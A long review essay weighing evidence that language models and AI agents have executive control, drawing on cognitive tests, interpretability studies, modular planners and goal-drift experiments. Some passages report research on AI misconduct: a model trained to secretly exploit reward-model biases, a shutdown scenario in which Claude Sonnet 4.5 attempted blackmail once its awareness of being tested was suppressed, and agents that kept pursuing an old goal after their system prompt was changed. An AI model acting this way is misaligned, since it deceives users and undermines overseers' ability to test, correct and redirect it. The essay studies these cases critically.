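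In the go/no-go test, the model presses for one colour and holds back for another. None of the nine large models ever pressed when it shouldn't have. People make these mistakes because they have to respond fast, but the text version has no time limit, so this result doesn't show that the models have better self-restraint than people. Other changes made for the text versions could likewise make a bad score misleading, and Hou and colleagues tested no humans on those versions.

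The 2-back test gave the opposite result. The model reads a series of letters and has to say whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Models often claimed a match where there was none, and the large ones were no better at avoiding this mistake than the rest. Only three models, Qwen3 4B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, told true matches from near misses better than people do. All three are from 2025, none is especially large, and they were the only models in the group that wrote out their reasoning before answering. The sample is small, but it suggests that some models may do their checking in the written reasoning that Patel treats as evasion.

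In the tests of confidence, the models' networks contained information about which answers were likely to be right, but the models' statements about their confidence didn't reflect it well, so they appeared to be poor at self-monitoring. After answering a question, each model said how confident it was. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, people had been more confident in the right one 71% of the time and models only 57% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The researchers also measured the probability that a model had given to the answer it chose. By that measure, the 41 models with enough usable data scored 76%, slightly better than people.

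In another test, the models could bet one sweet or two on each answer, and 37 of the 54 always bet the same amount. Gemma 3 27B was right 86.7% of the time and never made the larger bet. When the researchers changed the labels on the bets and swapped them, 30 of the 51 retested models mostly chose the same letter, whichever bet it stood for. They seem to have preferred one letter, so their bets are very weak evidence of how sure they were.

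### Whether the scores measure executive control

Miyake and colleagues distinguished shifting, updating and inhibition based on the pattern in people's scores. Hou and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in machines.

They sorted their 13 tests by origin into working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. Then they left out one family of models at a time and tried to predict its score on each test. They first used a single general dimension common to the other tests, then added scores on tests from the same group to see if these improved the predictions.

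Grouping the tests by ability helped by about 3%, which is too little to distinguish from no improvement. Of the 600,600 ways to divide the 13 tests into groups of the same sizes, 14.6% did at least as well. Hou and colleagues say that this doesn't prove the groups are equivalent to random ones, and that it can't show that models lack the abilities the groups are named after. The tests clustered more by group in human data than in the models, but that difference was also uncertain.

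The general dimension was much clearer. It accounted for 39% of the variation in scores, and larger models scored consistently higher on it. Digit span, a test of repeating a series of digits, had a correlation of 0.44 with Stroop performance in models, but only 0.06 in one human sample.

This weakens Luo and colleagues' suggestion of a general control mechanism, since a model that does well on one conflict task may do well on the next just because it is bigger. It also weakens the opposite argument, that a model's low score shows poor inhibition. When a person does badly on the Stroop task, we can call this poor inhibition because a century of human data links low scores to other things people find difficult. No such record exists yet for language models, so we can conclude only that the model did badly on the Stroop task.

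### Good memory and changing rules

Executive control includes shifting between rules. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this ability alongside memory in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*. They used six open-weight models from 2024, a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. They wrote 30 versions of the instructions because a model's score can depend heavily on wording.

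All six models could repeat 50 digits almost without error, while people usually manage about seven. This isn't very surprising, because the digits were still in the text the models were working from. Repeating digits backwards was harder. With 15 digits, Llama 3.1 70B got 83% right and the smaller Qwen2 got none. In the operation span test, which makes people check sums while they remember numbers, the models got at least 92% right, compared with roughly 53% for humans.

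Hou and colleagues found the opposite on operation span, where models scored well below people on average. Much of the disagreement probably comes from which models were tested, because the nine largest models in their study beat the human average. The two papers also compare models against very different human scores.

De Langis and colleagues then gave the models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The cards differ in the number, colour and shape of their symbols, and the player has to work out from feedback which of these to sort by. The rule changes without warning after 10 to 15 cards. Humans usually sort 70% to 80% of the cards correctly, and every model did well below that. A longer run with the same rule helped the models less than it helps people. The researchers also tried giving the models a strategy: keep the rule if the last answer was right, try another if it was wrong, and ignore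 everything but the latest feedback.

When a system remembers everything and has the strategy in writing but still doesn't follow it, the failure looks a lot like goal neglect. As with people, though, the lapse alone doesn't show what caused it.

De Langis and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning could serve as a kind of executive, picking out what matters and working on it. They used two reasoning models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning helped on the flanker task, where each problem stands alone, but not on card sorting, where the model has to carry a rule from one turn to the next. It was also very inefficient, with long deliberation over simple problems. Both models are small, so reasoning might still help larger ones with card sorting.

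A model can also fail because old information gets in the way of new, which psychologists call proactive interference. Suppose a nurse records a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, and someone asks for the latest value. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested models on a larger version of this problem. They gave models a stream of entries for 46 categories, such as tools and landforms, changed the word for each category between 3 and 400 times, and then asked for the last word in each.

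The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, as well as open-weight models. In every model, accuracy fell as the number of updates grew, dropping by about the same amount each time that number was multiplied by the same factor. To use invented numbers, if accuracy fell from 90% to 60% between 4 and 40 updates, it would fall to 30% at 400. Most wrong answers were values that had been correct earlier. Accuracy also declined when the researchers kept the length of the text constant, so length was not the cause. It fell less in larger models, while the maximum length of text that a model could take in made no significant difference.

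Telling the models to forget the old entries barely helped. Wang and Sun contrast this with people, who can drop an outdated association when told to, and whose memory stops getting much worse after a certain amount of interference. They think language models lack any such way to discard outdated associations.

This result is less decisive than it sounds. At 400 updates there are 18,400 entries, far more than in any human experiment. The largest models also still did fairly well at 400 updates, so Wang and Sun's description of accuracy as heading towards zero is a projection for those models.

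Rose and Colombo's pigeons learned to forget on a signal only after very long training, whereas the models got a sentence in English and no practice. A model trained on a signal to forget might do much better, though Patel would presumably say it had learned only a narrow skill.

### Not understanding the test

All these tests measure executive control only if the model knows what it is supposed to do. In a 2025 study of eight models, Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis questioned whether models know this on the n-back test, of which 2-back is one form. Researchers had earlier found that GPT-3.5 got worse as the matching letter moved further back, and interpreted this as a working memory limit much like the human one. Hu and Lewis concluded that such failures happen at least partly because models don't understand the task or don't stick to it.

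Suppose the letters in a 2-back test are G, V, G. The second G is a match, but a model that compares each letter with the one just before it will mark the second G as a non-match. Its score will suggest that it forgot the first G, when it was actually doing a 1-back test.

Hou and colleagues tried to address this by setting a minimum score on each test and analyzing separately the models that reached it. Thirty-two models reached it on the 2-back, and they still reported far more false matches than people did. But the minimum was low enough that 19 of those 32 had an accuracy below 60% when matches and non-matches counted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of them may never have understood the task.

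Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for the failures in Patel and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o named colours correctly on short lists, so it must have understood the instruction in some form. Wang and Sun's larger models must have understood theirs too, because they made no errors when there were few updates. In both studies, the models failed because of something that happened as the load grew.

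Failing to stick to a task is a failure of executive control, unlike misunderstanding the task. A model that starts a series by comparing letters two places apart and drifts into comparing adjacent letters has stopped following its assigned goal. A total score can't distinguish drift from misunderstanding, but a record of each answer might, because a model that misunderstood the task would be wrong from the first letter, while one that drifted would get worse during the series.

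### When models choose the goal

In every test so far, the experimenter set the goal. Two groups have studied what models do when they have some choice, which is closer to self-directed goals.

In a study reported in March 2026, Gaia Molinaro and colleagues compared people with four models on an open-ended learning task, in which players choose their own goals and learn how to reach them. Three of the models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The fourth was Centaur, which its makers had trained on data from psychology experiments to behave like people.

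People gradually tried different ways of reaching their goals, and their approaches varied from person to person. Most of the models either settled on one method that worked or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were much alike. Even Centaur matched the human choices poorly. Asking the models to reason first or adopt a persona made little difference. Molinaro and colleagues conclude that people should be wary of replacing human judgment with current models when choosing which goals to pursue.

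In a study for the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, Yi-Long Lu and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o to make up tasks. People's tasks reflected their personal values, such as openness to change, and their thinking style. GPT-4o's tasks were more abstract, less social and less physical. The researchers also told GPT-4o which values and thinking style to adopt, but its tasks didn't vary with these as people's did. Human judges nevertheless found its tasks more fun and more novel than people's.

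Both studies are good evidence that these models choose differently from people. That matters for using models to simulate human volunteers, which is mainly what Molinaro and colleagues were asking about. But the studies are weak evidence that the models have no goals of their own, because a self-directed goal doesn't have to be one that a human would pick.

The lack of variety between runs of GPT-5 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the runs all use the same trained network, while different people have different brains and histories. The fair comparison is with one person playing the game many times, who might well be repetitive too. GPT-4o's preference for abstract tasks, even when given other values, could mean that it has no goals guiding its choices. It could equally mean that it has a settled preference that a line describing other values doesn't change.

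A better reason to doubt that the models were showing self-directed goals is that the experimenters told them to choose. This would apply even if the models had chosen exactly as people do, because a model that picks a goal when instructed to is still carrying out an assignment. The human volunteers were following instructions too, but we know from the rest of their lives that they have aims of their own. To find out whether a model does, researchers would have to observe what it does after choosing a goal, for example whether it returns to that goal when it is no longer instructed to have one, or gives up an easy reward to reach it.

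## What a language model's design contains and what training adds

Patel and colleagues blame the transformer's design for their models' failure to name colours on long lists. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly suggests that AI models may struggle with long, complex tasks partly because they have nothing comparable to the cognitive control of the prefrontal cortex. But his main remedy is to train existing models partly on recordings of human brain activity, which makes sense only if training can supply at least some of the missing control.

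Engineers choose how many layers a transformer has, how many numbers it uses to represent each piece of text, and how information can pass from one place in the text to another. At each place, the network keeps a list of numbers, and every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Part of each layer is attention, which brings in information from earlier in the text. Most designs also include a part that works on each place separately. The design leaves the strengths of the connections to training, which starts from random values.

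Trained models write grammatical sentences and do sums, even though no part of this design is labelled "grammar" or "arithmetic". So the lack of a part labelled "controller" doesn't rule out a trained model having one.

### How attention can act as a gate

Attention compares a query from the current place in the text with a key from each place it can draw on. Queries and keys are both lists of numbers, and the better they match, the higher the score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares:

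wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Here n is the number of items, sᵢ is the score of item i, wᵢ is its share of the attention, and e is about 2.718. The shares add up to 1. Each item has a value, which is the information it can pass on. The network multiplies each value by its item's share and adds the results.

Suppose one item, the target, holds what the network needs, and all the others are distractors with equal scores. If the target's score is 3 higher than theirs, it counts for e³, or about 20, times as much as each distractor. Its share is then 20 out of 24, or 83%, against 4 distractors, but only 20 out of 59, or 34%, against 39. If its score is 6 higher, it counts for about 403 times as much as each distractor and gets 91% even against 39.

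These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism. The fall from 83% to 34% looks a little like GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on longer lists, but the resemblance isn't evidence that this kind of dilution caused that drop.

The formula allows both a weak gate and a strong one, and training determines which a network has. Even with many distractors, a strong gate needs only a modest lead. The target gets half the attention when its lead equals the natural logarithm of the number of distractors, so ten times as many distractors require an extra lead of only about 2.3.

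Patel is right that attention of this kind never excludes anything completely, because softmax gives every item some share. But with a lead of 10, all 39 distractors together would get less than 0.2%. Later layers can also cancel what earlier ones wrote by adding negative numbers to the running list. The design therefore doesn't rule out strong control, though a trained network may not have it.

### Gates that training produced

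Many neuroscientists think that working memory depends on two kinds of gate. An input gate controls what enters memory and where it goes, and an output gate controls what the brain reads from memory to respond. In computer models, clusters of prefrontal neurons serve as addresses for stored information. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum, help to open and close the gates.

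*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a transformer with no built-in gates learns to gate information. The task has two memory registers, each holding one symbol. At each step, the network receives an instruction to store or ignore, the name of a register and a symbol. It then outputs whether the symbol matches the one already in that register. If register A holds a 4, the correct answer to both "ignore, A, 7" and "store, A, 7" is "different", but only the "store" instruction replaces the 4 with the 7.

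The network had only two attention layers between its input and output. After training on 100,000 sequences, 60 times each, it got every answer right on 1,000 new ones. The best shortcut the researchers tried would have got only 80% right.

In the second layer, steps marked "store" received 87% of the attention and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4%. Traylor and colleagues used path patching to test whether this pattern caused the network's answers. They ran the network on two sequences that differed in a single word, then copied only selected internal numbers from one run into the other. If the answer changes, those numbers must have helped produce it.

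Changing "store" to "ignore" in the keys alone moved attention away from that step in every test. Changing the register name in the query alone made the network compare the new symbol with the other register's contents, and its answers changed accordingly. So the keys acted as an input gate and the queries as an output gate.

The researchers then trained 20 more networks with the same design and data, changing only the random starting values. Five got every answer right, and the other fifteen scored between 94% and just under 100%. Three of the five perfect networks also quickly reached 100% on two patching tests for gating. Many of the imperfect ones failed these tests, with scores as low as 49%, so they had probably found some other way to get most of the answers. An engineer's diagram would be identical for all 20 networks, so it wouldn't show which had learned to gate.

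Wang and Sun found that language models have trouble using only the latest of many values. The small network did this reliably, so using attention doesn't by itself cause the difficulty. But its task had only two registers and ten steps, far fewer than the categories and entries in Wang and Sun's test. Traylor and colleagues didn't test whether the gates would still work with more registers or new symbols. They mention that similar transformers learned a simpler storage task but had trouble with sequences unlike those in their training.

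Attention may also help explain why n-back tests are difficult for models. Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, trained small transformers on these tests and found that attention gradually concentrated on the correct earlier letter. Attention was spread more widely when that letter was further back, which they suggest might be why models do worse as the distance grows.

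The spread of attention might cause the errors, but both could also have a common cause, such as too little training on the harder versions. Someone could test this by artificially sharpening a trained network's attention and checking whether its accuracy improves. An improvement would show only that these networks had learned a weak gate for the harder versions, not that their design prevents a stronger one.

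### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented the word "rabbit", which it then used as the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

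*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model already represented "fight" at the start of the next line, which it ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the representation of "fight" with that of "light", the model ended the line with "the morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending had influenced the wording before it.

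This is a plan in a modest version of Bratman's sense, because an early choice limits later ones. It also shows that a network trained to predict the next word can represent more than the next word. But the plan has to last only a few words, and nothing in the test competes with it. Someone shopping for dinner has to keep a plan in mind for much longer and through many more distractions.

### A workspace for words the model could say

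The method behind this test, the Jacobian lens, connects a model's internal activity with words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that tends to make the model say that word, either immediately or later on. The researchers calculate how a small change in the running list of numbers at one layer affects the list at the final layer, and average the result over a thousand texts:

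J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_layer)

Here h_layer is the list of numbers at the chosen layer, and h_final is the list at the final layer, at the same place in the text or a later one. Multiplying h_layer by J and then applying the model's usual step for choosing words produces a ranked list of the words that h_layer tends to lead to.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that these patterns form something like a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, so that a person can talk about it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences.

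In one test, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this gave the expected new answer for 70% of 50 such questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

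The researchers also checked whether these patterns matter more than the rest of the model's activity. They used a different method to find how the model represented unspoken words like "spider", and divided each representation into a part inside the workspace and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they held the relevant workspace patterns fixed, swapping the outside part worked in only 6% of trials, so most of its effect had come through the workspace.

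In the experiment most relevant to executive control, researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. The model copied the sentence, and "orange" appeared in the lens as it did so. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. When they told it to ignore something, that thing appeared less often than when they told it to focus on it, but more often than when they gave no instruction. Similarly, telling people not to think about something tends to bring it to mind.

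So an instruction can keep something active inside the network while the network's output is about something else. This is a large part of what Miller and Cohen say a goal representation must do. The instructions to focus also tended to work better in larger models, which is a reason not to judge large models by small ones.

The workspace also seems to matter much less for well-practised tasks. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all these cases, but it affected only some of the answers. A researcher who had only read the lens might have wrongly concluded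 that the model was using the word to continue the passage.

Removing the ten most active patterns at each place in the text, across many layers, also harmed some abilities much more than others. The model's score on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero, and it became much worse at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. It still did about as well as before on multiple-choice factual questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Its performance on school maths problems held up better when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly.

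On Miller and Cohen's account, we would expect a difference like this between practised and unpractised tasks. The maths result also complicates Patel's view that written reasoning is a way to avoid a test of control. The model may be writing down work it would otherwise have to do internally, as a person does when adding up a long bill.

The researchers work at Anthropic and study its own models, so tests by others matter. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but not the main experiments.

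### Separate parts for separate jobs

Two other studies from 2026 look for specialised parts inside trained networks. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, used a second network to break a model's activity into simpler features, then grouped the features that responded to similar tasks. They settled on 270 groups, which they call parcels, as in maps of the brain. They described each parcel's function, and these descriptions were better than several simpler methods at predicting which new texts would activate the parcel.

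To test whether these parcels affected the model's answers, the researchers suppressed those that seemed to support a particular ability. This lowered the probability of the right answer more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. They also compared cases where a model refused a harmful request with cases where it complied. Refusals involved parcels with labels such as "Legal-Moral Evaluation", while compliance involved parcels such as "Concrete Action Processing". Adjusting the parcels to favour the refusal pattern raised the refusal rate of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, from 38.3% to 98.6% on one set of harmful requests.

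Sun and colleagues describe failures to refuse as problems of "behavioural control". The intervention shows that these parcels affect whether the model refuses, but calling this "control" is the researchers' interpretation. A general controller should also help the model to name colours or change rules in a card-sorting test. A part that only makes refusal more likely would have a much narrower function. A model that refused every request would also score perfectly on a set of only harmful requests.

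The parcels' activity also helped to predict brain scans of people listening to stories, with an average correlation of 0.407, compared with 0.367 for a standard language-model method. The predictions were especially good in several networks that include parts of the prefrontal cortex. The similarity is interesting, but listening to a story doesn't demand much executive control, and the researchers don't claim that the model and the brain are biologically equivalent.

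Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, asked whether a model's ability to judge short arguments depends on a small part of its activity. In one argument, the premises were that a desk is pink and that it must be pink if it is cool, and the conclusion was that it is cool. The model had to answer 1 if the conclusion followed and 2 if it didn't.

Each layer of Qwen3-8B, one of the two models the researchers studied, has 4,096 numbers at each place in the text, which can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The researchers looked for the fewest dimensions they could keep, replacing everything else at that layer with its average, while the model still judged the arguments correctly. Two dimensions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen, and one was enough at layer 21 of the other model, Gemma 4 12B.

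Keeping only these dimensions left the models about 99% accurate on the arguments but reduced their other abilities to chance or below. Removing only these dimensions lowered accuracy on the arguments from 99% to 51%, about chance, while factual knowledge, memory for words, multiplication and performance on a version of the Stroop task were unaffected. Both interventions lowered performance on a test with longer chains of deduction, as one would expect if it requires both this kind of judgment and other abilities.

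The Stroop result is evidence that, at these layers, what the models use to handle interference is separate from what they use to judge an argument. But Kean and Boix-Adsera used Stroop only as a comparison task and didn't look for the dimensions it depends on. Finding dimensions whose removal damaged Stroop performance but not the judgment of arguments would make the case for a separate control mechanism much stronger.

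Their label "logic" also needs care, because one or two dimensions could carry the verdict that an argument is valid but could hardly do all the reasoning behind it. In the last layer the researchers examined in Qwen, the "logic" dimensions mainly carried the choice between answering 1 and answering 2. Removing them ruined the model's performance on factual questions with those answers, but not on the same questions with the answers A and B. The choice between 1 and 2 can't explain the result at layer 22, where the factual questions with those answers were unaffected. Still, the last-layer result shows how easily one can mistake dimensions that carry a model's choice of answer for dimensions that do its reasoning.

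### Whether any of this is a controller

Several of these findings show parts of what a controller does, but none shows a complete one. The tiny transformer learned to keep and discard information, but it had only one task, and the meanings of "store" and "ignore" never changed. It never had to choose between goals or set one aside for another, as Miller and Cohen's visitor to England must when deciding which way to look.

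The workspace in Claude has more of the features on Miller and Cohen's list. It can hold something in response to an instruction, and many parts of the network can use what it holds. It also drops items when the subject changes. When the researchers gave the model a list of animals followed by a list of colours, the animals soon disappeared from the workspace. With lists of unrelated words, it held only about six words at a time.

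But holding a goal is different from choosing which goal to hold. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified what determines which information enters the workspace. A controller would have to determine this, or at least influence it. The selection may be spread across many parts of the network, which would be enough on the functional reading of the argument but not on the modular one.

The best evidence for something like a module may come from another 2026 study, by Pengrui Han and colleagues. According to Kean and Boix-Adsera, it found partly separate groups of neurons for broad kinds of ability, including language and executive reasoning. Disabling the neurons for one kind of ability mainly harmed tasks of that kind. Researchers have similar evidence from damage to the bird's NCL. The evidence from language models would be even stronger if disabling the "executive" neurons made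 a model worse at Stroop, n-back and card sorting together, but left it able to read the words and name the colours.

### Goals that nobody put in the prompt

Nearly all these experiments study assigned goals. Claude chose the word "fight" itself, but only as a way to complete the couplet it was writing, and it could make that choice without having chosen the goal of writing a couplet.

One experiment comes closer to showing a goal that doesn't depend on the prompt. Researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the automatic scorers that help train assistants, and to hide this from users. Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to this model and found the words "reward" and "bias" even when it was about to answer an ordinary question like "What is 17 times 23?" The words never appeared in a similar model without the hidden goal.

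So training can leave a trace of a goal that persists across unrelated conversations. But the researchers put this goal there on purpose, so it was still assigned, though not by a user. The experiment also only read the model's activity without changing it, so the words may show that the model represents facts about its training, but not that those representations drive what it does.

The same researchers returned to the blackmail story that Mumford retells, in which an office assistant faces shutdown. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the news of the shutdown, "threat" and "survival" appeared in the lens. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" had also appeared, which suggests that the model suspected a test. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the patterns for words like "fake".

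The word "survival" is weak evidence that the model wants to survive and hides this when it thinks someone is testing it, because anyone summarising the story would probably use that word, whether or not they wanted the assistant to survive. The researchers removed the patterns connected with suspicion, not the ones connected with survival, so the experiment can't show whether a wish to survive caused the blackmail. A better test would be to remove the "survival" patterns as well and see whether the blackmail stopped. Even then, the goal might come from the story, and researchers would have to find out whether it also guided the model on tasks where nobody had mentioned a shutdown.

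## Agents on long tasks, with and without an added controller

If a language model has trouble keeping to a goal because it lacks a controller, giving it one should help. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) tested this with a planner made of six modules, most of them modelled on functions that neuroscientists assign to parts of the prefrontal cortex. Each module is a separate copy of GPT-4 with its own instructions. In 2025, Nature Communications published a version of the paper as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*.

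The work grew out of the finding that language models often moved between unconnected rooms when planning a route through a building. When asked about such a move separately, they could tell that it was impossible. Some patients with frontal lobe damage similarly break rules that they can state.

### A planner made of six modules

One of the tests was a text version of the disc-moving puzzle that Miyake and colleagues used with students. Three lists replace the pegs, and numbers replace the discs. Only the last number in a list can move, and only to the end of a list that is empty or holds smaller numbers. Suppose list A holds 0, 1 and 2, and the aim is to get all three into list C in that order. One planning cycle runs like this:

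1. The task decomposer sets a subgoal, which is to leave 0 in A and put 1 and 2 in B. This will free 0 to move to C.
2. The actor proposes two moves. If it proposes moving 1, the monitor rejects the move because 2 is in the way, and the actor tries again. The only legal moves are 2 to B and 2 to C.
3. The predictor works out how the lists would look after each move. The planner then repeats steps 2 and 3 from those positions, so that it looks two moves ahead.
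4. The evaluator estimates how many moves would still separate each position from the subgoal. Moving 2 to C comes out better, because it leaves B free for 1.
5. The planner adds that move to its plan, and the orchestrator checks whether the lists now match the subgoal. They don't, so the planner goes back to step 2. Once they match, it starts working towards the final goal.

GPT-4 alone solved 11% of the problems with three numbers. With two worked examples it solved 46%, and the planner solved 74%. With four numbers, GPT-4 alone solved 2% and the planner solved 24%. The planner never made an illegal move on either version, while 30% of GPT-4's moves alone on the three-number problems were illegal. The planner also found 95% of the shortest four-step routes between rooms, compared with 20% for GPT-4 alone.

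Extra computing alone doesn't seem to explain the planner's gain. The planner called GPT-4 about 43 times per problem, but when several copies of GPT-4 all did the same job and debated their answers, they solved only 25% of the three-number problems. The task decomposer's instructions also included a known strategy for this puzzle. Giving plain GPT-4 the same strategy helped, but its best score was still only 50%, so the strategy seems to explain only part of the gain.

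Mondal and colleagues then removed parts of the planner one at a time, much as researchers damage parts of an animal's brain, and tested what remained on the three-number problems.

| Version of the planner | Problems solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74% | 0% |
| Without the task decomposer | 50% | 0% |
| Without looking ahead | 32% | 0% |
| Without the monitor | 27% | 31% |

Without the monitor, the planner broke the rules about as often as GPT-4 did on its own. This result is good evidence that GPT-4 lacked some of a controller's functions, and supports Mumford's and Buckner's view that adding parts to a language model can help.

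But the added modules were all GPT-4. The model could already judge whether a move was legal and predict its result, but it couldn't reliably use these abilities together at the right time. An ordinary program provided that coordination by calling the modules in a fixed order. So the experiment shows that a modular controller can work, but it doesn't show that modules are necessary, because a single network could learn the same coordination internally.

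The models are also old. The GPT-4 versions date from 2023 and early 2024. The only other model, Llama 3 70B, solved 50% of the three-number problems inside the planner. Many current models reason at length before they answer, which may already do some of what the monitor does, so the modules might help them much less.

### What the modules do for goals

The modules helped least on the test that most resembles outcome devaluation in rats. GPT-4 had to find a route to the larger of two rewards, and then the researchers changed the rewards' values. The planner solved 48% of these problems, compared with 31% for GPT-4 alone and 54% for GPT-4 with worked examples. There were only 13 problems, so the planner, though good at reaching a goal without breaking the rules, was about equal to GPT-4 with examples at adapting when the goal's value changed.

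The researchers assigned all these goals by writing the aim and the rules into the modules' instructions, and they gave the monitor examples of how to check a move. The task decomposer chose subgoals, but only as steps towards an aim it had no means of questioning. The evaluator compared positions by their distance from the goal and had no standard for comparing goals.

Modules like these might still matter to a system with its own goals. It could hardly carry out a project it had chosen if it kept making moves it knew were impossible. But being able to carry out a project doesn't explain where the project came from, and neither does anything in the planner.

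### Controllers in the harness

Most agents in use today have no module named after a brain function, but their harness does part of the same job. A coding agent, for example, may write a plan to a file, tick off the steps and run tests after each change. *From chat to act*, an introduction to AI agents for rheumatologists, describes an "orchestration layer" around the model, with separate parts for memory and planning. AutoGPT, an early agent, recorded its progress in an external memory. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes such agents as repeating a loop of planning, acting, reflecting and revising.

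Repeated checks matter because a written plan can be wrong. *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (2025) distinguishes agents that carry out their first plan whatever happens from agents that get feedback on their progress. An agent of the first kind may keep its goal and still fail, because it can't detect that a step hasn't worked.

Harnesses also differ in whether developers fix the order of steps in advance or the model chooses the next step and the tool to use, a distinction drawn in *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment*. If developers fix the order, their code does much of the controlling, whereas if the model chooses, it does more of the controlling and the harness mostly stores information. The planner built by Mondal and colleagues falls in between, since its code determines when the monitor runs and GPT-4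 produces its verdict.

An older debate in philosophy bears on whether a controller in the harness is part of the system. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he always has it with him, consults it without hesitation and trusts what is written in it. A plan file that the harness shows the model at every turn meets much the same conditions. Critics reply that Otto's notebook is only a tool he uses.

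The argument about machines doesn't depend on whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind, as long as it is consistently about either AI agents or the language model alone. If the claim is that agents have no controller, the harness counts, because an agent is a model running in a harness. The harness doesn't count if the claim is only about the model, but then the conclusion doesn't extend to agents. In either case, the model has to act on the goal, and it can drift away from a goal that is in its context window the whole time.

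### Drifting from a goal that stays in view

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured such drift in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt made the agent a portfolio manager with a single goal, such as limiting the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails from stakeholders and news about successful competitors then pushed it towards a different goal, such as profit, but included no instruction to change its goal.

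The main score compares a run under pressure with a run without any:

drift = share of the budget invested according to the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

If an agent invests 80% of its budget according to the goal when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. If it invests a larger share according to the goal under pressure, its drift counts as zero.

All four models, versions of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, drifted to some degree. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored from 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored from 0.25 to 0.37. Training may have inclined the models towards low emissions, which would be a small sign of a preference that didn't come from the prompt. But the emails and articles arguing for low emissions may also have been more persuasive.

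Drift fell in every model when the prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal. In the hardest setting, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Drift also correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text, which is a little like what babies do in Piaget's hiding test.

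Within a year, newer models largely resisted this kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models except the older GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and put the record of its decisions in their context window. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on drifting. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

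In a harder version, the agent had to keep emissions low at first and switch to profit once it passed a threshold. GPT-4o mini again managed the portfolio first and left it in a bad state. Most of the newer models then recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable companies. But they didn't sell the old low-emission stocks, although their instructions were to use the whole budget.

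This looks a lot like goal neglect. Unclear instructions can cause similar behaviour, and GPT-5 mini did much better once its instructions made clear that the budget included stocks it already held. But some models still failed in the takeover experiments, which used this clearer wording.

Miller and Cohen point out that a controller also has to be able to drop a goal. Menon and colleagues tested this with agents that had been pursuing profit, rewriting the system prompt after 15 rounds to make the goal minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons first usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

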